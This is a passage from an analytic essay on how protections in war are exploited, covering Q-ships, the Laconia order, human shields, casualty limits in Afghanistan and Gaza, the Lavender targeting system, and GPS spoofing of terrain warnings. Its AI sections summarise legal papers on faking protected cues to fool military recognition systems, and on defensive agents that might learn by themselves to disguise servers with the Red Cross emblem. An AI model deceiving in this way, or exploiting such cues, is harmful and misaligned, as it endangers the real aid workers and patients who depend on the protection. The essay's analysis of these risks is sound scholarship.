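| Share of Britain's supply shipping | about 18% | about 39% |

More than half of the difference between the two campaigns, 1.2 million tons out of 2.2 million, came from terrifying neutrals. A submarine that was perfectly safe on the surface would not have terrified them. Holtzendorff called panic essential to success and wanted the campaign to begin the day it was announced, so that neutral governments would have no time to prepare.

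His letter does not mention decoys, but it does discuss armed ships. He thought that freedom to sink them all would not be enough, because it would probably only make up for the losses he expected from further arming. He therefore counted British countermeasures as lowering the yield of restricted warfare, but they can account for at most part of the extra million tons of sinkings.

The navy had also wanted this for some time. Admiral Scheer's memoir, in the War Times Journal, includes an earlier forecast for 1916 whose figures add up to about 630,000 tons a month. At a conference in August 1916, ministers and commanders argued over American money, British shipping reserves and the risk that Denmark or Holland would enter the war. In the official history's account, nobody cited the danger from Q-ships. Hindenburg put off the decision because Romania had just joined the enemy and he had no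 troops to spare for the Dutch and Danish frontiers.

Germany's public explanation was similar. In *Germany's Policy of Unrestricted Submarine Warfare, 31 January 1917*, a note to the American government, the German ambassador Bernstorff (1917) blamed Britain's "war of starvation" and the Allies' refusal to discuss peace. In a separate memorandum, which the American ambassador Gerard forwarded from Berlin at the same time, Germany complained that British and French merchant ships carried guns for attack. The Baralong would have been a useful excuse, so its absence from the main note suggests that Q-ships were not Germany's main concern.

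Historians disagree about how much the decoys mattered. Coder reports that some believe Q-ships did more harm than good because Germany used them as an excuse for harsher attacks, and she herself calls them a ready-made justification. The official history attributes the change in German opinion to four other causes: the naval staff's confidence, the success of the 1916 campaign, the failure of peace talks and the feebleness of those who objected. British official historians had little reason to blame a British ruse, but the German documents support their account. In *Total Rhetoric, Limited War*, Holger Herwig also identifies the critical document as the memorandum in which Holtzendorff promised victory by "slide-rule calculations".

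Q-ships therefore changed submarine captains' behavior much more than their government's policy. A captain who had heard of the Baralong had good reason to fire from under water. But the policy also exposed large liners and neutral ships to attack without warning, though a Q-ship was nearly always a small steamer or sailing vessel. A government worried mainly about decoys could have limited such attacks to small ships.

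Holtzendorff's submarines met his target, sinking an average of about 650,000 tons of shipping a month from February to June 1917, but Britain did not sue for peace. The United States declared war in April, and convoys then made ships harder to find and more dangerous to attack.

### Laconia and Nuremberg

After the war, governments restated the old rule in the London Protocol of 1936, which Germany joined that year. It bound submarines to the same rules as surface ships. A submarine could not sink a merchant vessel before putting passengers and crew in a place of safety, and lifeboats counted only if land or another ship was near enough in the prevailing weather. The only exceptions were for ships that persistently refused to stop or actively resisted search. The Protocol made no special provision for decoys, and the British and American navies used Q-ships again in the Second World War.

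In September 1942 the German submarine U-156 torpedoed the British liner Laconia off West Africa. The ship was carrying about 2,700 people, some 1,800 of them Italian prisoners of war. When the submarine's captain, Werner Hartenstein, learned that Italian prisoners were aboard, he began a rescue and broadcast in plain English that he would not attack any ship that came to help, provided nobody attacked him. British officers who picked up the message reportedly suspected a trick. Four days after the sinking, an American bomber found U-156 on the surface, towing lifeboats and displaying a red cross flag, and bombed it. Hartenstein put the survivors off and dived.

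The submarine was probably still a lawful target, because a home-made flag does not give a warship the legal protection of a hospital ship. But the rescue had kept it on the surface, and the bomber's crew took advantage of that. The next day Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, forbade all attempts to rescue survivors of sunken ships.

The attack clearly prompted this order, but the policy was older. In the first winter of the war, Dönitz had told his captains to rescue nobody and to ignore the lifeboats of the ships they sank. Some captains still helped survivors. The Laconia order ended what was left of a practice he already considered a hindrance.

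In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal declined to convict Dönitz for attacks on British merchant ships, because Britain had armed them, told them to report submarines by radio and ordered them to ram submarines where possible. But it held that sinking neutral ships without warning in declared zones broke the 1936 Protocol. The judges found no certain proof that he meant the Laconia order to make his crews kill survivors, but said that its ambiguity deserved the strongest censure. They also rejected his defence that rescue was too dangerous, ruling that a captain who could not rescue a merchant crew had to let the ship go.

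Dönitz received ten years, but the tribunal said his breaches of submarine law had not added to the sentence. It cited a British order of May 1940 to sink all ships on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. It also cited Admiral Chester Nimitz's statement that American submarines had waged unrestricted war in the Pacific from the first day. At that point, Japanese decoys had given the United States no reason to wage war that way. This strengthens the suspicion that navies abandoned prize rules mainly because submarines were far more useful without them.

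### Feigned surrender in the Pacific

On land, Allied soldiers in the Pacific war often killed Japanese soldiers who tried to surrender, and many later said they had feared a trick. In August 1942 an American marine patrol on Guadalcanal landed near a Japanese position after hearing that men there might surrender. Japanese troops killed all but three of its 25 members. It is uncertain whether anyone had planned a deception, but the story spread as a warning against trusting white flags. Elsewhere, wounded or surrendering men did set off hidden grenades.

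Fear is one of several explanations. The historian John Dower, in *War Without Mercy* (1986), emphasizes racial hatred on both sides. Many Americans also wanted revenge for the treatment of Allied prisoners. The Japanese military taught that capture was a disgrace, so genuine surrenders were rare and any apparent one looked suspicious. According to a 1943 American intelligence report quoted by the historian Niall Ferguson, soldiers had to be promised ice cream and three days' leave before they would bring prisoners in alive.

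If that report is right, fear of ambush cannot have been the whole reason, because few men who expected a grenade would have taken the risk for ice cream. Soldiers also had a safer option than either trusting prisoners or shooting them, and some used it, making prisoners strip before they came close. The tricks were real enough to make caution reasonable, but they don't explain why soldiers killed men who had already shown they were unarmed.

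### The compliance paradox

Armies now use software to help decide what to attack, and lawyers have begun to ask what happens when an enemy fakes protected status to deceive it. Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei open the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026) with a hypothetical case. A surveillance system detects a convoy that sends humanitarian transponder codes, moves like a medical evacuation and matches entries in a protected registry. The system recommends against an attack, and the weapons system holds its fire. The convoy, made up of unmanned carriers, then releases armed drones that kill the defenders. The article is a legal argument about where the technology may lead and reports no such attack.

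The paper defines AI-to-AI perfidy in four steps. One side simulates a protected cue, designs it to fool the enemy's recognition system, and so makes that system hold fire or change course. The deceiving side then exploits this restraint to harm people. The intent belongs to the humans who design or direct the deceiving system, so the definition doesn't require a machine to intend anything.

Article 37 refers to inviting an adversary's confidence and leading him to believe something, but a classifier only turns signals into probabilities. Some lawyers therefore conclude that the ban covers only the deception of humans. White, Kwik and Velenczei reply that the ban exists to keep signs of protection reliable. In their view, a system that holds fire because of a false sign has relied on that sign in the sense relevant to the ban, whether or not the system believes anything.

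They support this with what they call the compliance paradox. The more faithfully an army builds its systems to respect protected signs, the more easily an enemy can deceive them by faking those signs. If the law allowed such fakes, states would be tempted to make their systems give protected signs less weight, or ignore them. That would endanger real ambulances and their patients, who had no part in the deception.

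Submarine captains faced the same temptation, but software lets fakes spread much more widely. Each Q-ship needed a disciplined crew of 70 to 100 who could keep still under shellfire, while an army could copy a signal that fools one enemy system to every vehicle it owns. Fakes might therefore pass the limit q* very quickly. Because a machine applies its rule consistently, an attacker can also probe it until he finds what triggers it. A captain could look through his periscope for hinges on a suspected Q-ship, but the trigger for a machine may not resemble a sign of protection at all. It could be, for example, a broadcast that sounds like random noise to people but that a classifier labels as a medical convoy.

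It is less clear that a legal ban would remove the temptation. In the inspection game, harsher punishment for fakers lets the other side honour more genuine signs, but only if someone enforces it. By the article's own account, proving intent would be hard, since a state could claim that its system had learned the trick by itself. Investigators would need access to the system and its design records, which a country at war will rarely give them.

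The paradox is also weaker if an army has options besides obeying a sign or ignoring it. In the invented case, the system might have held fire while a drone took a closer look or a human stopped the convoy at a distance. Demanding more evidence also carries a risk, because an ambulance with a broken transponder may fail the test. But an army that demands more evidence is choosing how to verify protection, and it still has a duty to respect that protection.

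### Machines that might learn to pose as the Red Cross

A machine could also fake protection without being ordered to. Kwik and Adriaan Wiese discuss this possibility in the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025; IHL is international humanitarian law). They consider software agents that defend military networks, learn by trial and error, and are rewarded for reducing successful attacks. Such agents can already set up decoy systems to confuse intruders. An agent might detect in its data that attackers tend to spare the ICRC's computers, or pick up from online text that the ICRC is protected, and then disguise a military server as an ICRC one. Kwik and Wiese argue that this is feasible but give no case of an agent doing it.

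The trick would work only against opponents who respect the emblem. In January 2022 the ICRC disclosed that hackers had broken into servers holding its data on more than 515,000 people, so the disguise would not deter everyone. An agent that mostly faced criminals might never learn it. An agent that faced a law-abiding army would have more to gain, but it would erode that army's trust in the emblem, and real aid workers depend on the army's restraint.

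This would usually not be perfidy, because a purely defensive disguise does not kill, injure or capture anyone. But Article 38 of the Protocol forbids improper use of the red cross emblem whether or not it deceives anyone, so it would not matter whether the disguise fooled a person or another machine. Kwik and Wiese conclude that the operators' ignorance would be no excuse. Posing as an ordinary civilian network, by contrast, seems lawful as long as it serves only for defence. Lawyers also disagree about what counts as an emblem online. A copy of the ICRC's website that displays the red cross clearly uses the emblem, but it is harder to say whether an internet address or a pattern of traffic does.

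Kwik and Wiese suggest that developers add human-supervised training that rules out certain signs, domains and addresses, while leaving the agent free to invent other defences. They acknowledge that combining the two kinds of training is technically hard, partly because such an agent has so many possible actions. They also propose that protected organisations adopt a digital emblem backed by certificates, which an agent would be very unlikely to forge.

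## Human shields and rising limits on civilian deaths

Fighters can also benefit from the protection given to other people by staying close to them rather than imitating them. In 2016 several hundred Islamic State fighters escaped from the Syrian town of Manbij by placing civilians in their convoy of 500 vehicles. The Pentagon said it held fire because it feared hitting the civilians. *No Good Options against ISIS Barbarism* (Dunlap, 2017) treats the escape as evidence that human shields work.

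### How a shield protects a fighter

The principle of proportionality forbids an attack if the likely harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker expects, but it sets no numerical limit. Armies add rules of engagement, orders on when and at what troops may fire, which can be stricter than the law. Some armies also use a preset casualty limit, the number of civilian deaths an officer may risk in one strike without asking a superior.

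A strike within the limit can still be unlawful. Killing three civilians to hit a trivial target may be disproportionate, while a strike likely to kill 20 may be lawful if the target is important enough. A preset limit makes decisions quicker and more consistent, but the enemy can exploit it by staying close to enough civilians to exceed it. If officers may risk up to five civilian deaths, a fighter who sleeps in a building with six civilians is safe unless someone more senior approves the strike. Armies usually keep such rules secret, but an enemy can learn something about them by noticing which buildings aircraft don't strike.

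Using human shields can help the weaker side even when it doesn't prevent an attack. If the army fires anyway, the civilian deaths may turn survivors and foreign opinion against it. Raising the limit on civilian deaths takes away the protection fighters get from shields, but it also leads to more deaths that their side can use against the army.

Dunlap, a law professor and retired US Air Force officer, suggests that commanders count the discouragement of shielding as part of the military advantage of a strike. He accepts that this would kill more civilians at first, but argues that fighters who escape may go on to kill many more. The policy might deter an enemy who only wants to survive, but an enemy who also gains from dead civilians has less reason to stop. It also perversely weakens the protection of civilians used as shields, since the more often an enemy hides behind them, the more of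 them an attacker could justify killing.

American planners drew another lesson from Manbij. They said they would use surveillance to work out when fighters were about to leave a town, and strike before the fighters could seize civilians.

### What the law requires of each side

Article 51(7) of Additional Protocol I forbids using the presence or movements of civilians to shield military targets. The companion treaty on civil wars does not mention human shields, but *Rule 97. Human Shields*, HRVoices' copy of an entry in the ICRC's study of customary law, explains that the treaty's general duty to protect civilians also rules out using them as shields. The ICRC's definition requires a specific intent to prevent an attack. A fighter who goes home to his family at night endangers them, but he is not necessarily using them as shields.

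Under Article 51(8), one side's violation does not release the other from its duties to civilians, including the duty to take precautions. The attacker may still strike a shielded target, but must count the shields as civilians when judging proportionality.

The US Defense Department's manual on the law of war once said that harm to human shields would not make an attack disproportionate. The department removed that sentence in December 2016, after much criticism. Under the revised manual, the side that uses shields is responsible for their injuries, provided the attacker has taken feasible precautions. Dunlap goes further, arguing that people who shield a target are taking part in the fighting and need not be counted, whatever their state of mind. Taken literally, this would let a gunman remove a hostage's protection by standing behind him, which Article 51(8) exists to prevent.

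Neither Israel nor the United States has ratified Protocol I, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. Customary law still requires both to observe proportionality.

### Geiß on unequal wars

Geiß (2006), in *Asymmetric conflict structures*, argued that very unequal wars invite negative reciprocity because the weaker side has no chance of winning by ordinary fighting. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, the American-led coalition flew more than 20,000 sorties and lost seven aircraft to enemy fire, while the Iraqi air force reportedly never left the ground. An army in that position looks for an obstacle that superior weapons can't overcome, such as the enemy's duty to spare civilians. Weaker armies have always been tempted to abuse that duty when defeat was near, but in very unequal wars they have a reason to do so from the first day.

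The stronger side can tolerate occasional shielding, because it gives up only a few targets. Once shielding becomes systematic, Geiß expects the stronger side to feel compelled to attack anyway. It can do so without openly rejecting the law, by taking a broader view of what counts as a military target, who is taking part in the fighting, or how much advantage an attack offers. Each side then comes to expect violations from the other, and in the worst case both stop observing the rules.

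Weakness does not always lead to abuse, however. Geiß mentions rebel movements, including the African National Congress in South Africa, that promised to obey the law of war because they wanted to appear legitimate. He also expects the stronger side in a war between states to keep obeying the law as long as the weaker side's abuses don't change the strategic balance, because it can tolerate them. He is more pessimistic about wars that states fight across borders against armed groups that don't seek legitimacy.

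His evidence that shielding makes the stronger side relax its limits on civilian deaths is weak. He relies on Israel's explanation that civilians died in Lebanon in 2006 because Hezbollah had put its missiles in populated areas. Hezbollah did hide weapons there, as the UN's humanitarian chief also complained, but a government under criticism has reason to give this explanation whether or not shielding changed its decisions. Afghanistan is a better test because American commanders there first responded to the same abuse by making their rules stricter.

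### The Afghan directive of 2009

American and Afghan government forces killed 828 civilians in 2008, 64 per cent of them in air strikes, according to a UN count reported in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to limit airstrikes in Afghanistan to help reduce civilian deaths* (2009). General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander, issued a tactical directive on 2 July 2009 to limit such strikes. Garamone's *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians* (2009) explains that it allowed troops to bomb homes only under very limited conditions. If Taliban fighters took cover in a residential compound, a unit could break off and wait for them instead of calling in aircraft. Troops in danger could still defend themselves.

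A reporter asked McChrystal's spokesman whether the directive would encourage insurgents to take cover behind civilians. "They already are," he replied, and said their tactic was to make foreign troops escalate fights inside villages. Another NATO spokesman told the Pulitzer Center that the Taliban deliberately staged attacks that would lead to civilian deaths. Commanders who believed this had good reason to tighten the rules, since an air strike on a village gave the Taliban what they wanted.

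Many soldiers, too, thought the rules gave the Taliban what they wanted. In February 2010, during an offensive in the town of Marjah, Lance Corporal Travis Anderson complained, "They're using our rules of engagement against us." His platoon had repeatedly seen men drop their guns into ditches and walk away among civilians, according to WBUR's *Snipers Harass US, Afghan Troops Moving In Marjah* (2010). Troops could not fire at people who committed no hostile act and showed no hostile intent. CBS News' *Soldiers Decry Military's Use of Force Rules* describes a lieutenant in the same offensive who asked for an air strike on a compound where he believed a sniper was hiding. His superiors refused because civilians might have been inside and nobody had seen a muzzle flash. The report adds that it was unclear how often fighters escaped by putting down their weapons.

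The civilians in another house near Marjah had no such protection, and two American rockets killed 12 people there. NATO said the rockets had missed their target by about 600 metres. The Afghan interior minister said instead that insurgents had captured civilians and were firing from the house, and that the troops did not know anyone else was inside. If he was right, the captives were useless as shields, because the troops could not hold their fire for civilians they did not know about.

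It is also uncertain whether the rules led to more American deaths. The Washington Times (2013) found that deaths in 2009 and 2010 rose faster than troop numbers, but called a connection with the rules "difficult to confirm". American forces were carrying out more raids, and the Taliban were planting more homemade bombs, which killed more NATO troops than anything else did. The rules did reduce the air and artillery strikes that protect soldiers in an ambush.

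The benefit to civilians is clearer. International and Afghan government forces killed 828 civilians in 2008, 39 per cent of all civilian deaths, and about 600 in 2009, 25 per cent of that year's 2,412. The UN attributed much of the fall to the directive. Total civilian deaths still rose, because insurgents killed more civilians.

General David Petraeus kept the directive's main limits when he succeeded McChrystal, who lost his command in June 2010 over remarks in a magazine article, although the change of command gave him an easy opportunity to abandon it. His updated version, quoted in an August 2010 release on DVIDS, the US military's news service, forbade subordinate commanders to add restrictions without his approval. Officers had feared for their careers if they called in a strike that killed civilians, so some of them may have been stricter than McChrystal intended. Preventing that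 extra strictness could make the rules less frustrating without giving up their protection for civilians.

### The loosening of 2017

In 2017 the United States lifted a different restriction, on when its forces could strike the Taliban. After NATO's combat mission ended in 2014, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, American forces could strike only if fighters directly threatened American or allied forces, or if the Afghan government was about to lose a major city. In October 2017 Defense Secretary Jim Mattis told Congress that he had removed the requirement for the enemy to be close to friendly troops. Military Times (2017) reports that aircraft could now attack Taliban fighters wherever they found them, for instance in an assembly area or a training camp. Mattis also sent advisers to lower-level Afghan units so that more of them could call in American air support.

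Mattis mentioned human shields, but as a reason for taking care. According to the transcript published by the Senate Armed Services Committee, he said that the enemy endangered innocent people by fighting from among them. He justified the change by saying that air power would make the Afghan army bolder and convince the Taliban that they could not win. President Trump had announced in August that he would lift restrictions, and had described the new aim as killing terrorists instead of building a nation.

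Years of complaints that adversaries exploited the rules may have made it easier to win support for the 2017 change. At the hearing, Senator Deb Fischer called the previous administration's rules "very restrictive" and said that sorties against enemy targets had fallen by 84 per cent between 2010 and 2015. But much of that fall came while the United States was withdrawing from the war. Geiß's theory fits the change poorly, because neither the reasons Mattis gave nor the targets he named depended on fighters hiding behind civilians.

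*US Slams New Study on Afghan Civilian Casualties* (Gul, 2020) reports a finding by Brown University's Costs of War project that the number of Afghan civilians killed in American and coalition air strikes had risen by 330 per cent since the change. The US military called the analysis one-sided, disputed its data and objected that it ignored civilians killed by the Taliban and Islamic State.

Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show that each strike became more dangerous, because there were many more strikes. Task & Purpose's *What Mattis’ New Rules Of Engagement Mean For The War In Afghanistan* had warned of another risk. During the earlier surge, American spotters at the front had directed air strikes, but this time aircraft would depend more on Afghan soldiers to mark targets.

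### Whether civilian deaths led to more attacks

McChrystal argued for restraint partly on the grounds that killing civilians creates more enemies. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010) tested this claim by comparing civilian casualties with later insurgent attacks in the same places. According to PRI (2013), the data covered 4,000 civilian casualties and 25,000 clashes, and each incident that killed or hurt civilians led to about six more clashes on average.

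In Afghanistan, the study found that attacks increased locally in the months after civilian deaths, which is some evidence that relatives and neighbours of the dead joined the insurgency. If Taliban propaganda had caused the attacks, a mistaken air strike in one district should have led to violence in others, but the study found no such effect. If villagers had simply stopped giving information to NATO, attacks might have risen immediately, but they did not.

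The same study found no similar reaction in Iraq and noted that the effect might therefore depend on the conflict. Luke Condra and Jacob Shapiro, who both worked on the study, later examined Iraq more closely and reported in 2012 that attacks there rose after coalition forces caused civilian casualties and fell after insurgents caused them. *Civilians hold both sides accountable for civilian casualties* (Shapiro 2014) points out that arguments about drone strikes often rest on untested claims about how civilians will react.

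These results suggest that bombing fighters who use human shields benefits an army less than it might seem to. A commander knows what he has lost when he lets a fighter escape, but the six later clashes are spread over months and nobody can trace any of them to a particular strike. Even a commander who cares only about his own troops is therefore likely to underestimate how much restraint benefits them. The Iraqi results also suggest that fighters suffer for killing civilians themselves, though they don't show whom civilians blame when an air strike kills people whom fighters used as shields.

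### Gaza after October 2023

On 7 October 2023, Hamas fighters attacked Israel from Gaza and killed about 1,200 people. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that the Israeli military had changed its rules on risk to civilians within hours. The Times had reviewed dozens of military records and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, according to the Jerusalem Post. In earlier wars with Hamas, officers could generally order a strike only if they expected no civilian deaths, though they could sometimes risk five and, rarely, ten. Under the new rules, mid-ranking officers could risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. On a few occasions, commanders approved attacks on Hamas leaders that put about 100 civilians at risk.

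The new rules also let the military strike fighters at home with their families. It had previously waited until they were outside and alone. The limit of 20 civilian deaths applied even to relatively low-ranking members of Hamas. A uniform limit is a poor guide to proportionality, because killing a junior fighter usually brings less military advantage than killing a commander.

The military also used fewer "roof knocks", in which aircraft hit a roof with a small munition to tell the occupants to leave. The Jerusalem Post points out that international law does not require roof knocks, though it does require effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Warnings can also allow the target to escape. The news agency JTA recounts that a senior commander of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group in Gaza, survived an attack in 2014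 thanks to warnings meant for civilians. In 2023 the military struck him without warning, killing him and 20 members of his extended family, including a baby.

The monitoring group Airwars counted 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, for a total of at least 2,040 deaths. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* describes this as almost five times as many such strikes as the group had recorded in any comparable period anywhere. One attack, on the Jabalia refugee camp on 31 October, killed at least 126 civilians, 68 of them children, and between 12 and 24 fighters.

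Crawford (2025) reports that direct violence had killed 68,123 people in Gaza and the West Bank and injured 179,750 by 3 October 2025. That total is based largely on Gaza Health Ministry figures, which do not separate civilians from fighters and cannot show how many people would have survived under the old rules.

The Israeli military acknowledged changing its rules of engagement but said it had consistently used lawful methods. It called the conflict unprecedented and argued that such conditions affect which targets an army chooses and what precautions are feasible. It also said that Hamas hides among civilians and does not try to obey the law. On this view, a rule against striking fighters at home would give them all a refuge each night, and those who survived could join another attack like that of 7 October.

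Critics reply that the families had not chosen to shield anyone, and that the law protects them regardless of what Hamas does. The Times also found that the military often failed to review the civilian harm from its strikes or to punish officers for wrongdoing. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, some experts think that without serious investigations on the ground, nobody can say for certain whether a particular attack was lawful, even one that killed a very large number of people.

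Hamas's use of civilian areas helps explain why a higher limit gave the military so many more targets, but not why the limit rose when it did. Hamas had operated among civilians for years while the lower limits applied, and the military raised them too quickly for any new use of shields in Gaza to have prompted the decision. A senior officer told the Times that the leadership had changed the rules because it believed Israel's existence was at stake. This partly supports Geiß, who expected restraint to last only while the stronger side felt able to maintain it. But the restraint ended because of an attack on Israeli towns and a much more ambitious war aim, the destruction of Hamas.

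### Target lists and the time to check them

The Times also reported that Israel had developed an unproven system that used AI on a vast scale to find targets. Israel struck so quickly, according to the report, that officers found it hard to confirm that the targets were legitimate.

The Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 had given a more detailed account in April 2024, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the military used it although checks had found it wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. Some officers spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to make sure the target was a man. The military denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems were tools to help analysts, who had to verify independently that each target met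 the legal requirements.

If the officers' figures are right, the list may have included about 3,700 people who were not militants. Neither a casualty limit nor a proportionality judgement protects against this error, because both are applied on the assumption that the intended target is lawful.

The software alone does not explain such short checks. It creates the backlog, but commanders decide whether to add staff, wait or approve names faster. At 20 seconds each, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At an hour each, the checks would take about 154 officers a month, working eight hours a day. Finding that many trained analysts in wartime would be hard but not impossible for a national army, which could also have struck fewer targets.

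### Separating shielding, aims and speed

An example with invented numbers shows how the three causes combine. Suppose an army finds ten fighters a day. Four are away from civilians, three are in buildings where each strike would kill four civilians, and three are in buildings where each strike would kill 15. The army strikes every fighter its casualty limit allows.

| Situation | Limit of 5 deaths per strike | Limit of 20 deaths per strike |
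|---|---|---|
| Ten fighters found | 7 strikes, 12 civilian deaths | 10 strikes, 57 civilian deaths |
| Two of the isolated fighters move in with 15 civilians each | 5 strikes, 12 civilian deaths | 10 strikes, 87 civilian deaths |
| Software finds five times as many fighters, placed as in the first row | 35 strikes, 60 civilian deaths | 50 strikes, 285 civilian deaths |

At the lower limit, the extra shielding prevents two strikes and adds no deaths. It adds 30 deaths a day only after the army has raised its limit. Fighters could also raise the toll under the lower limit by moving in with four civilians instead of 15, but that would not protect them. Faster targeting multiplies deaths at either limit. The table does not count people the software wrongly marks as fighters.

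The 2017 change in Afghanistan mostly added strikes, with no reported increase in the number of civilians an officer could put at risk. In Gaza, the military reportedly raised that limit and found targets faster at the same time. Investigators cannot separate the two effects using Airwars's count, since either would produce more strikes that kill at least 15 people. They would also need to know how many deaths officers expected from each strike, how long those officers spent checking the target and how many people actually died. The military has the first two figures, but according to the Times, it often did not try to find out the third.

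## False alarms provoked until the alarm is turned off

Airline pilots have begun switching off a warning that keeps aircraft from flying into mountains, because transmitters meant to confuse drones keep setting it off. About 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and officials contributed to the *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024) by OPSGROUP, an association for people who run international flights. They ranked the damage to this warning as their greatest safety concern.

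### How a false signal orders a climb

The basic terrain warning system uses a radio altimeter, which measures the aircraft's height above the ground directly below. The system warns the crew if the ground is coming up too fast, or if they are close to it without the landing gear down. Because the altimeter measures only straight down, the system gives little notice of a steep mountainside ahead. The enhanced version adds a look-ahead function, in which a computer compares the aircraft's position and altitude with a stored map of terrain, obstacles and runways, and projects a warning zone in front of the aircraft. If high ground falls inside the zone, a loud voice tells the crew to "pull up".

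The position and altitude come from GPS, whose satellites transmit at about 50 watts from 20,000 kilometres away. A transmitter on the ground can easily drown out their signals with noise (jamming) or replace them with counterfeits (spoofing). Spoofers often jam first, which forces the receiver to search for satellites again with no recent fix to compare against. It may then accept a position 60 to 200 nautical miles from the true one.

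The terrain computer can take its horizontal position from the aircraft's inertial sensors, but it still needs GPS for altitude. If an airliner is cruising at 37,000 feet over 3,000-foot hills, and a false GPS signal puts it at 500 feet, the ground on the computer's map appears to be 2,500 feet above the aircraft, so the computer issues a command to climb.

Obeying a false warning to climb can be dangerous. An airliner at cruising height has little spare speed, and OPSGROUP received reports of crews who lost speed rapidly in the climb and came close to stalling. Passengers may not be wearing seat belts, and other aircraft may be flying just above. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, warned in July 2024 that pilots had responded to false alerts by climbing fast without telling air traffic control.

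Many crews thought they could prevent this by deselecting GPS in the flight management computer, which steers the aircraft along its route. That protects the route but not the warning, because raw satellite data goes straight to the look-ahead function, according to *Effects of Manipulated GNSS Signals on Aircraft and Mitigation Measures* (2025), a leaflet from IFALPA, the international pilots' federation.

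False warnings can also continue for hours after the aircraft has left the spoofed area. The terrain computer may keep the false altitude in memory even if the GPS receiver has recovered. The receiver may also seem to have recovered when it hasn't. A spoofer can broadcast false orbits for satellites that are still below the horizon, with a time stamp set in the future. When the aircraft flies out of range, the receiver picks up the real satellites overhead and gives a correct position. When the other satellites rise an hour or more later, the receiver still holds the false orbits for them and doesn't replace them, because the time stamp makes them look current. The position it gives becomes less accurate as it uses more of these satellites.

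OPSGROUP thinks this may have happened to a United Airlines flight from Delhi to Newark on 1 August 2024, which was spoofed early on and had erratic tracking the rest of the way. Restarting the receiver may not help unless the restart also wipes the stored orbits. IFALPA warns that the effects can last into the aircraft's next flight.

### What crews switch off, and how often

A crew can silence the look-ahead function with a terrain override switch, which leaves the basic warnings working. OPSGROUP advises crews to do this at cruising height if their airline's procedures allow it, and to obey any basic warning without delay. It also suggests setting a reminder to restore the system at a certain point on the route rather than at a certain time, since spoofing may have changed the aircraft's clock.

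Suspending the look-ahead function at cruising height gives up very little protection, because airliners usually fly higher than any mountain. In the alarm model, the rate of real dangers there is close to zero. The main exception is an emergency descent over mountains after a loss of cabin pressure. The function is much more valuable near an airport, but false warnings also occur there, sometimes all the way to landing. A crew that leaves the override on, or cannot clear the false data, has to land with only the basic warnings.

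Spoofing began to affect airliners seriously in September 2023. It affected about 300 flights a day by January 2024 and about 1,500 a day by August. Between 15 July and 15 August 2024, it affected 41,000 flights, or nearly 1,300 a day. These figures are estimated from the positions that aircraft broadcast, and estimates vary. *GPS Spoofing Risk changes, grows* (OPSGROUP, 2024) put the average for the second quarter at 900 a day, three times the figure in OPSGROUP's final report.

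Nobody has a comparable count of false terrain warnings. One air traffic control centre logged 2,021 reports of GPS interference in the first seven months of 2024 and classed 595 of them as spoofing. They included 36 terrain warnings and eight climbs without clearance. The true numbers were probably higher, because the centre counted only what controllers reported.

The number of crews who switch the warning off is also unknown. OPSGROUP wrote in mid-2024 that "many are inhibiting the system", but gave no figure. In its survey of almost 2,000 crew members, about 70 per cent rated their concern about spoofing and safety as very high or extreme. Those ratings don't show whether they switched the warning off, and worried pilots were probably more likely to answer. Crews also described what OPSGROUP calls spoofing fatigue: "We see this all the time now, so we stop reporting". If crews stop reporting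 spoofing as it becomes more common, reports will become a worse guide to how often it happens.

Later figures measure different things. *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association IATA, reports that the rate at which aircraft lost GPS altogether rose from 28.1 losses per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024, then to a provisional 57.1 in 2025. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover. *GNSS Interference*, an article from the pilot training company FlightSafety, cites a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) count of about 900 spoofing reports a day worldwide in June 2025.

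Regulators have mostly responded with advice. The FAA updated its guide for pilots in March 2026, and the guide lists false terrain warnings among the signs of interference (AVweb, *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release*). An extract in RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* lists mistrust of cockpit systems and slow responses to alerts as possible effects on pilots. EASA (2026) issued new guidance in July, with standard phrases for pilots and controllers, and pointed out that no cockpit alert distinguishes jamming from spoofing.

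### An attack on somebody else

Hardly any of this interference is aimed at airliners, and OPSGROUP found no case of anyone deliberately targeting a civil aircraft. Armies spoof GPS to make drones and guided missiles miss. In the Black Sea, Russian forces misled ships from a disused oil rig until Ukraine destroyed it in August 2024. Strictly speaking, nobody is exploiting the terrain warning, but the case shows that false alarms can lead the people who run a safeguard to suspend it even when nobody wants that result.

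The lack of intent to cause false alarms makes the problem harder to end in one respect. A burglar stops setting off an alarm once the guard turns it off, but an army still has the same reason to confuse drones after airline crews silence their warnings. Airlines therefore need equipment that works despite the interference, or governments that will restrain their own forces. IATA calls military forces the most significant source of deliberate interference and wants states to coordinate with them through the UN's civil aviation agency.

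One simple repair is to pull the terrain computer's circuit breaker and reset it in flight, which can clear the false data. Operators who do this told OPSGROUP they saw no more false warnings afterwards, but that evidence is anecdotal. Manufacturers worry that a pilot might pull the wrong breaker, and on some aircraft the breakers are outside the cockpit. Unlike the override, though, the reset gives the crew a working warning for the approach.

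New software could reject sudden jumps in position or time, and new wiring could let crews isolate the terrain computer from a corrupted receiver. Aircraft could also carry antennas that block signals from suspicious directions, as military aircraft do. OPSGROUP put the price of these antennas at $10,000 to $100,000 each, and US export rules restrict their sale. Receivers that use more satellite networks and frequencies would help only briefly, because spoofers could imitate those too.

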